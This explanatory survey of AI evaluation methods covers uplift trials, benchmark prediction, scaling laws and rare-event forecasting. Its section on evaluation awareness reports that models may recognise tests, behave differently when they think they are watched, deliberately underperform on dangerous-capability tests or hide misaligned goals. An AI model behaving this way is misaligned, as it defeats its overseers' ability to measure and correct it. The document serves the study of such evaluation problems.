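Usage records show what a model wrote, but seldom what the user managed to do with it. A randomised trial can measure that by randomly assigning people to work with or without the system. The two groups are then alike on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the system.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. Of the participants,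 76 could use the internet but not language models, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it. One more success in the first group and one fewer in the second would have reversed the order. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with models and 18.8% without. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of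 success.

The more detailed results lean towards a modest benefit:

- 68.8% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without. This fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059).
- At 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models got that far.
- A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

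The researchers decided on the pooled analysis after seeing the results, which weakens it, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. Still, the interval's upper end makes an improvement of more than about 2.6-fold unlikely for beginners using models from mid-2025. Newer models or more skilled users could do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

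### Software developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

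Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had saved them 20%. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, and METR gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but by the developers' forecasts the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

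METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). It considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

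Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on a quarter of a developer's work and 5% on the rest. The overall saving is about 19%, but if the developer withholds the tasks in that first quarter from the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR is considering running shorter, better-paid trials, choosing the tasks itself, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks. The last option would prevent developers from withholding particular tasks, but those who rely most on AI would be even less likely to take part.

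In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI features made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on one complex task, with a wide confidence interval. This differs from METR's first result but doesn't contradict it, because the two studies involved different people, tools and code.

### Results about the system and results about the people

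The headline figures from these trials describe people working with a system, compared with similar people working without it. They also depend on the alternative. If someone published an excellent video course on growing cells, the measured benefit of a language model would probably fall, even though the model hadn't changed. Some of the more specific findings can be assigned to one side or the other:

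| Finding | What it mainly describes |
|---|---|
| Language models often gave the novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents | The system |
| 40% of the novices with models never uploaded an image for analysis | The people |
| Both groups of novices rated YouTube more helpful than any single model | The task and the alternatives |
| Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions | The system, judged by demanding users |
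| Developers thought AI had saved them time when it had cost them time | The people |
| AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well | The people and the system together |

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' overoptimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. Only the last two are clearly limits of the system, and the projects' high standards contribute to those too. The researchers caution that the evidence for each cause is only suggestive.

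Dividing the effect between the model and its users would require testing the same kind of people with different models, and the same model with different kinds of people. Neither trial did this, since each compared access to AI with no access. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but they had recruited only beginners. An expert might notice a wrong reagent that a beginner would order.

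### When a model recognises the test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be a feature of the situation, common in tests and rare in ordinary use. Suppose a model gives forbidden help in 10% of cases when it thinks the user is real and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 75% of test runs, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. If it suspects one in only 5% of real conversations, the rate in use will be 9.6%. If the suspicion didn't change its behaviour, both rates would be 10%, however often it suspected a test. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how often a model suspects a test and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour.

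The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 conversations, 413 of them from evaluations. They chose up to five questions for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could work poorly on another. The AUROC for separating tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each developer's family scored highest.

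Some of that skill may be irrelevant to recognising tests. In one experiment, all the models rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more typical of ordinary use than those written by other models, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variance in the ratings. Li and colleagues partly correct for this by treating the answer to a direct question as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly.

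Evaluators can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Williams and colleagues used both methods on GPT-5.2. They also looked for reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the model, which they call metagaming.

| | Conventional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
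| Metagaming | 61.9–76.0% (alignment tests only) | 0.12% |

The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations lack most of these clues, and their rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. This is one of the best arguments for replay, though the evidence so far comes from a single model made by the company that developed the method.

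Remarks about being tested are less common in models' reasoning in other evaluations. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models admit to being influenced by hints about a user's preferences, found such remarks in fewer than 5% of runs in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Removing those runs hardly changed the main result. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Researchers with access to a model's activations can check whether they differ between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. A probe's success doesn't show that a model uses the information.

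Several experiments suggest that models can behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the influence of models' own values on their answers. The note may have worked partly as a request to be careful, so a suspicion the model forms by itself could have a different effect. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem altered the activations that distinguish evaluation from ordinary use, which changed how readily models complied with harmful requests.

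A model that recognises a test does not necessarily act on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. Researchers can check this by inserting such remarks into a model's reasoning, or deleting them, and letting the model continue. Across eight open-weight models and four benchmarks, the resulting changes in behaviour were mostly small, with moderate shifts for some models. The same paper cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

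This reply is fairly convincing about the remarks themselves, but less so about whether the model recognizes a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a model may still recognize a test after the sentence saying so is deleted. The paper also cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more often and got higher safety scores. The mention may not be the cause, because a crudely harmful request both looks like a test and invites refusal.

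Recognising a test can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, or misbehave because it believes nothing in a simulation has real consequences. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether to adjust the result up or down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an online overview, reports that METR named the problem as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and answered "Uncertain" on whether the model could hide misaligned goals. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

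### NIST's work on context

NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* (the agency now often writes SI, for "super intelligence", instead of AI) calls context "crucial" and says that the right way to measure a component can depend on the setting in which the system operates. In 2024, NIST announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, a programme that combines model tests, red-teaming and field tests in which people use the system.

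NIST also runs the Metrology Center, an online catalogue that sorts metrics and measurement methods by stages of a system's life, including operation and monitoring. One method compares people's accuracy with and without a system's explanations, so it measures the people as well as the system. NIST doesn't endorse the methods it lists, and the stage labels are at best a rough guide. For example, the catalogue includes operation and monitoring among the stages for the ARC-AGI puzzles but not for the comparison of people's accuracy.

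Keller and colleagues list open questions about context, such as how far an evaluation for one use applies to another, whether measures of general problem-solving predict success at specific tasks, and how well pre-release tests predict a system's usefulness and risks after release. They also want reproducible field methods for tracking outcomes over time, estimating how well safeguards work, and describing long exchanges between people and AI. One of their example questions is whether AI helps people with realistic biological laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues have begun to answer it for beginners.

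They also observe that developers and researchers usually evaluate AI with little input from its future users or experts in the field where it will be used. Those people could help set the weights in the averaging formula, since hospital staff are more likely than a model's developer to know how often a doctor dictates in a noisy corridor.

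## How well measurements predict behaviour

Suppose the hospital has finished measuring its dictation program. A doctor about to dictate an unusual referral letter wants to know whether the program will get that letter right. The radiology department, which has never used the program, wants to know how accurate it would be on radiology reports. The finance office wants to know whether to wait for next year's version. The safety officer wants to know how often in a million dictations the program will turn a dose of 5 mg into 50 mg. The same test results bear on all four questions, but each answer also depends on an assumption that the test can't check.

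| Prediction | What the measurement supplies | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one new item | A response curve or a record of past results, plus the item's demands | The rated demands cover what makes this item hard for this system |
| Average success on a new set of tasks | The system's scores on other sets | Scores on the different sets are related in this system as they were in earlier ones |
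| Behaviour of a system not yet built | A trend across existing systems | The trend continues |
| Rate of a rare event in wide use | Failures or near-failures in a modest sample | The sample resembles real use, including its most dangerous part |

### One new item

Forecasts from ADeLe's demand levels had an average AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. *Beyond Scores* (2026) similarly estimated the fine-grained abilities of 41 models from one mathematics benchmark and used them to predict which items each model would solve on another. Across six pairs of benchmarks, the average AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. Forecasts from each model's overall accuracy scored 0.5, because they were the same for every item. Item response theory with a single ability also scored 0.5, presumably because it has no difficulty estimate for an item that no system has tried. All the benchmarks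 covered mathematics, so the result provides little evidence about transfer from mathematics to law.

Even a forecaster that knew a model's exact chance of success on every item would have an AUROC below 1 if the model's results varied between attempts, because a model with a 70% chance of success on an item still fails it three times in ten. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, the forecaster's AUROC for single attempts would be only 0.83. An AUROC of about 0.8 can therefore come from a mediocre forecast of a consistent model or a nearly perfect forecast of an erratic one. Running each item many times and comparing the forecasts with the success rates would distinguish the two.

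Such a forecast can be useful even if the model is erratic. With the same even spread of forecasts, a firm could give the model only the items with forecasts above 90%. That would be a tenth of its work, and the model would get 95% of it right. If the firm handed over everything, the model would get 50% right.

### New sets of tasks

Researchers have two main ways to predict a benchmark score without running the whole benchmark. One is to run a few well-chosen items, as metabench does. The other is to estimate the missing scores in a table of models and benchmarks from the known scores. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) points out that methods of the second kind use only total scores and discard the information in individual answers. However, they use far fewer resources because they don't require access to the model.

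The largest recent study of the second approach is by Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fills 23.3% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds and predicts each missing score as a sum:

predicted score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction

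The correction comes from two factors fitted to whatever the offsets leave unexplained. This example leaves out a step that rescales each benchmark. Suppose the overall level is 0.4 in log-odds (a score of 60%), the model is 0.8 better than average and the benchmark is 1.2 harder than average. The sum is 0.4 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0, so the predicted score is 50%. If the benchmark tests coding and the model is better at coding than its overall performance suggests, the correction might add 0.3 and raise the prediction to 57%.

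When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 percentage points, though a few errors were much larger. That median is about as low as such data allow, since the researchers note that changing the harness alone can move a score by more than 5 points. The method also ranked 84% of pairs of models correctly on a benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least 5 points apart. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether a benchmark is worth running than for choosing between two models with similar scores.

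Predicting scores for a new release is a harder test. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted the method only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement comes from counting each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 30 known scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 30 errors lies between the fifth and sixth smallest errors on the 20 predicted scores. The typical error on the predicted scores alone must therefore be larger than 2.6 points, but the paper's summary doesn't give it.

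BenchPress can predict a model's score on a benchmark that is new to that model, but only if other models already have scores on it (at least eight in the main analysis). It can't predict results on a set of tasks that no model has been tested on. The radiology department would need either results from other dictation programs on its reports or a way to rate the demands its reports place on a program.

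Zeng and Papailiopoulos also stress that a predictable benchmark is still useful. Running it can reveal where a model fails and whether it has seen the test data. If evaluators stopped running every benchmark whose results they could predict, they would stop collecting evidence that the predictions still hold.

### Systems that don't exist yet

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, chiefly compute, the number of arithmetic operations. Fitting one normally requires several models of different sizes that were all trained in the same way, because some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. Few researchers can afford to train such a family. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to use public models from many families instead. Their method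 assumes three relations:

benchmark scores ≈ γ · *S*

*S* ≈ θ_f · log *C* + ν_f

log-odds of success on the target task ≈ β · *S* + α

*S* is a short list of latent factors, such as general capability and programming, and *C* is training compute. θ<sub>*f*</sub> and ν<sub>*f*</sub> differ between model families and describe how efficiently each developer turns compute into capability. The other coefficients are the same for every model.

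In a hypothetical example with a single factor, *S*, the log-odds of success on a task are 2*S* − 5. Two model families each gain one unit of *S* for every tenfold increase in compute, but family A's *S* is one unit higher than the other family's at the same compute.

| | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | *S* = 2, success 27% | *S* = 3, success 73% |
| Family B | *S* = 1, success 5% | *S* = 2, success 27% |

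The two families follow different curves when plotted against compute, with only two points on each, but all four models lie on one curve when plotted against *S*. An analyst can therefore combine their data.

Ruan and colleagues estimated the factors from eight common benchmarks and 77 base models in 21 families. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variance in scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family of comparably trained models.

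The researchers tested prediction by fitting the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's small Llama-2-7B, then predicting the results of the 30 trained with more. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, where earlier researchers had thought ability appears suddenly at a certain model size. The factors predicted results much more accurately than compute did. In May 2024 the researchers also published their fitted formulas, and that September they checked them on 20 models released since. They report that the formulas extrapolated accurately, including to Llama-3.1-405B. This is unusually good evidence, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the new results.

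Scores on simple benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require many steps. The evidence comes from very few models, because only the top 10% on each of two agent benchmarks were held out for testing.

In all these tests the strong models already existed, and the researchers knew their scores on the standard benchmarks. The results are therefore useful for predicting how an existing model will do on a test that is hard to run from its scores on easier ones. For a model that nobody has trained, the analyst has to predict *S* itself, which requires knowing the efficiency of a model family that may not exist yet.

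Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoid this problem by using release dates. They compared six methods, which start from either compute or the date and go to the benchmark score directly or through an intermediate measure. One such measure was the first factor from other benchmarks. The other was Elo, the rating from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. They divided 38 models into four groups by date and repeatedly predicted the next group from the earlier ones. These are the typical errors for the leading models, in percentage points:

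| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A prediction with an error of 8 points is useful for planning but not precise enough to determine which side of a threshold a model will fall on. The best figure probably also understates the error a little, because it is the lowest of six from a small and noisy set of leading models.

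They then predicted that by January 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems, would reach 54% for models in their own simple harness and 87% for the best harness available. The choice of harness therefore mattered more than a typical forecasting error. The method also assumes that scores can approach 100%, but OpenAI later found faulty problems that may limit a system to 84% unless it knows the expected solutions. A system might then reach 87% partly through contamination, so a forecast can come true for a reason unrelated to the trend behind it.

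*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that observational scaling laws do not separate capability from model size, because their main factor largely follows the number of parameters. The paper proposes a model that treats size as one influence on capabilities and estimates the capabilities separately. On a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, this model's predictions of results outside the data used to fit it were more accurate than those of observational scaling laws, both on average and on most tasks.

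*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that as models grow, performance levels off on some tasks and gets worse on others. A neural network trained to continue a model's record of past accuracy, without assuming a particular curve, had an average error of 2.0 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for logistic scaling laws. Both errors are small, but they are for predictions about later stages in the training of models whose earlier accuracy the network already had, which is easier than predicting how next year's products will perform.

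A good fit can also be misleading. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that training models on the tested tasks can make performance look more predictable and makes it harder to compare models over time. If most developers prepare their models for a benchmark, scores may closely track compute. A forecaster could then mistake the effect of this shared practice for a general relationship between compute and capability, and would discover the error only when the practice changed.

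### Rare events

Suppose a safety officer tests a dictation program on 3,000 dictations that mention a dose, and it gets every dose right. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the probability of 3,000 successes is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the test can't rule out 1,000 wrong doses in a million. As a rule of thumb, the bound after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

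Those trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 dictations were 300 sentences, each read by ten doctors, and the program always treated a sentence the same way regardless of who read it, the test would contain only 300 independent trials and the upper bound would be 1%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more out of a small test. A model that refuses a dangerous request might comply once in 10,000 attempts, and a yes-or-no result hides this. They therefore estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Then they extrapolate from the most dangerous requests:

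1. Draw perhaps 1,000 requests at random and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a request is.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests and convert the scores back to probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes, and the researchers assume the one called Gumbel. In practice this means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk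 by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecasts continue like this:

| Worst request in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| | measured | measured | forecast | forecast | forecast |

A chance of one in a million is too small to measure practically by counting replies, so for most of the experiments the researchers chose a specific harmful sentence and calculated its probability directly from the model's word probabilities. This takes little compute, but it leaves out other wordings of the same instructions.

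The total risk can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 independent requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%.

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for instructions on making each one. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

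| | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The difference between one in a billion and one in a million still matters to a company that handles billions of requests.

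A smaller experiment measured something closer to what a developer needs to know. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 requests and counted the replies that contained a keyword from the instructions. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one request would work more than half the time.

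The forecasts improve on the 3/*n* rule because they can warn of a failure before one has happened, but like the rule, they assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues ensured this by generating both with the same prompt. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their millionth request won't resemble a random draw from the first thousand. The forecasts also reached at most about 1,000 times the sample size, and the researchers checked them against other generated requests, not real use.

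### Test scores against outcomes in use

One test can predict another even if neither is closely related to practical results, so some researchers compare test scores with what happens in use. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three open-source projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 proposed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They decided whether they would accept each change into the project, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

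Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides all acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose changes they accept for 34% of the problems gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or failed to solve the problem, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

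The adjustment is uncertain. The 68% is based on 47 changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. An unadjusted score of 34% could therefore become anything from 42% to 62% after adjustment. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject whatever the tests reject. It checked 31 rejected changes, covering 27 problems, and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. OpenAI's audit found many more such faults among the problems that models often failed. If the tests reject more valid solutions than METR assumed, the real gap is smaller.

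The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The study is evidence against taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real problems. It provides less evidence about whether the benchmark ranks models correctly. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but that depends on which models one includes, and METR treats it as weak evidence.

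The most direct comparison for safety comes from the replay experiments at OpenAI, in which Williams and colleagues predicted rates of misbehaviour before a release and measured them afterwards. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence for the method, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so last year's rates would probably give a high correlation too.

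The researchers compared predictions from replay for GPT-5.4 with a forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. Their registered hypothesis was that replay would do better, but the results didn't support it. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 types of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It beat OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, on six of the nine types for which that test gives a prediction.

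| How much the real rate changed | Replay closer than "no change" |
|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 8 of 11 types |
| By less than that | 3 of 9 types |

Williams and colleagues emphasise the first row because a developer most needs a warning when something changes. This is fair, since a forecast of no change can never give such a warning. For types whose rate did change by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But nobody knows before the release which types will fall in which row, so a developer who sees replay predict a doubling has to decide whether the model has changed or the replay software has introduced an error, as happened with calculator hacking.

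Outside researchers can replay the public WildChat conversations, though this is the less accurate option. In 63.9% of comparisons, this method correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Neither study tested whether its figures stay accurate once developers optimise for them, or whether a model that recognises a test behaves differently in use. Repeating the comparison for each new release would help answer both questions.

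### Predicting without explaining, and the reverse

Pimpale and colleagues got their best forecasts by starting from a model's release date, although they see no inherent reason why the date should affect performance. The date helps with prediction because later models usually have more compute and better training methods behind them. If a company finished a model in January and held it back until July, the model's forecast score would rise but the model would be no better. The release date therefore doesn't explain the score, and the forecast will be wrong when an intervention breaks the usual link between release date and training.

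Zeng and Papailiopoulos used GPT-5.5 to predict missing benchmark scores from the results of five similar models. With the real names of the models and benchmarks, its median error was 3.5 points, better than BenchPress. With the names hidden, its error rose to 4.7, about the same as BenchPress. The names presumably let it use what it had learned in training about each model's reputation, and perhaps published scores. This method works well for filling in missing scores, but it wouldn't tell a developer why a model does badly on long documents, or how its score would change if the documents were twice as long.

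A correct explanation can also give poor predictions. Suppose careful experiments have established that a model solves 95% of short calculations and 20% of long ones, and that the number of steps causes the difference. A firm wants to know how often the model will get the firm's own calculations right. If 10% of them are long, the model will get 87.5% right, and if 60% are long, it will get 50% right. An evaluator who doesn't know the firm's mix can't tell which figure applies, and testing the model further won't help. Counting the model's errors on the firm's calculations from last month would give a better forecast for this month.

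The clerk's advantage lasts only while the work stays the same. If the firm starts sending longer calculations, the clerk's figure will be wrong until enough new errors accumulate to correct it. The evaluator can update the forecast as soon as they learn how many calculations are now long, and can suggest splitting the long ones before any fail.
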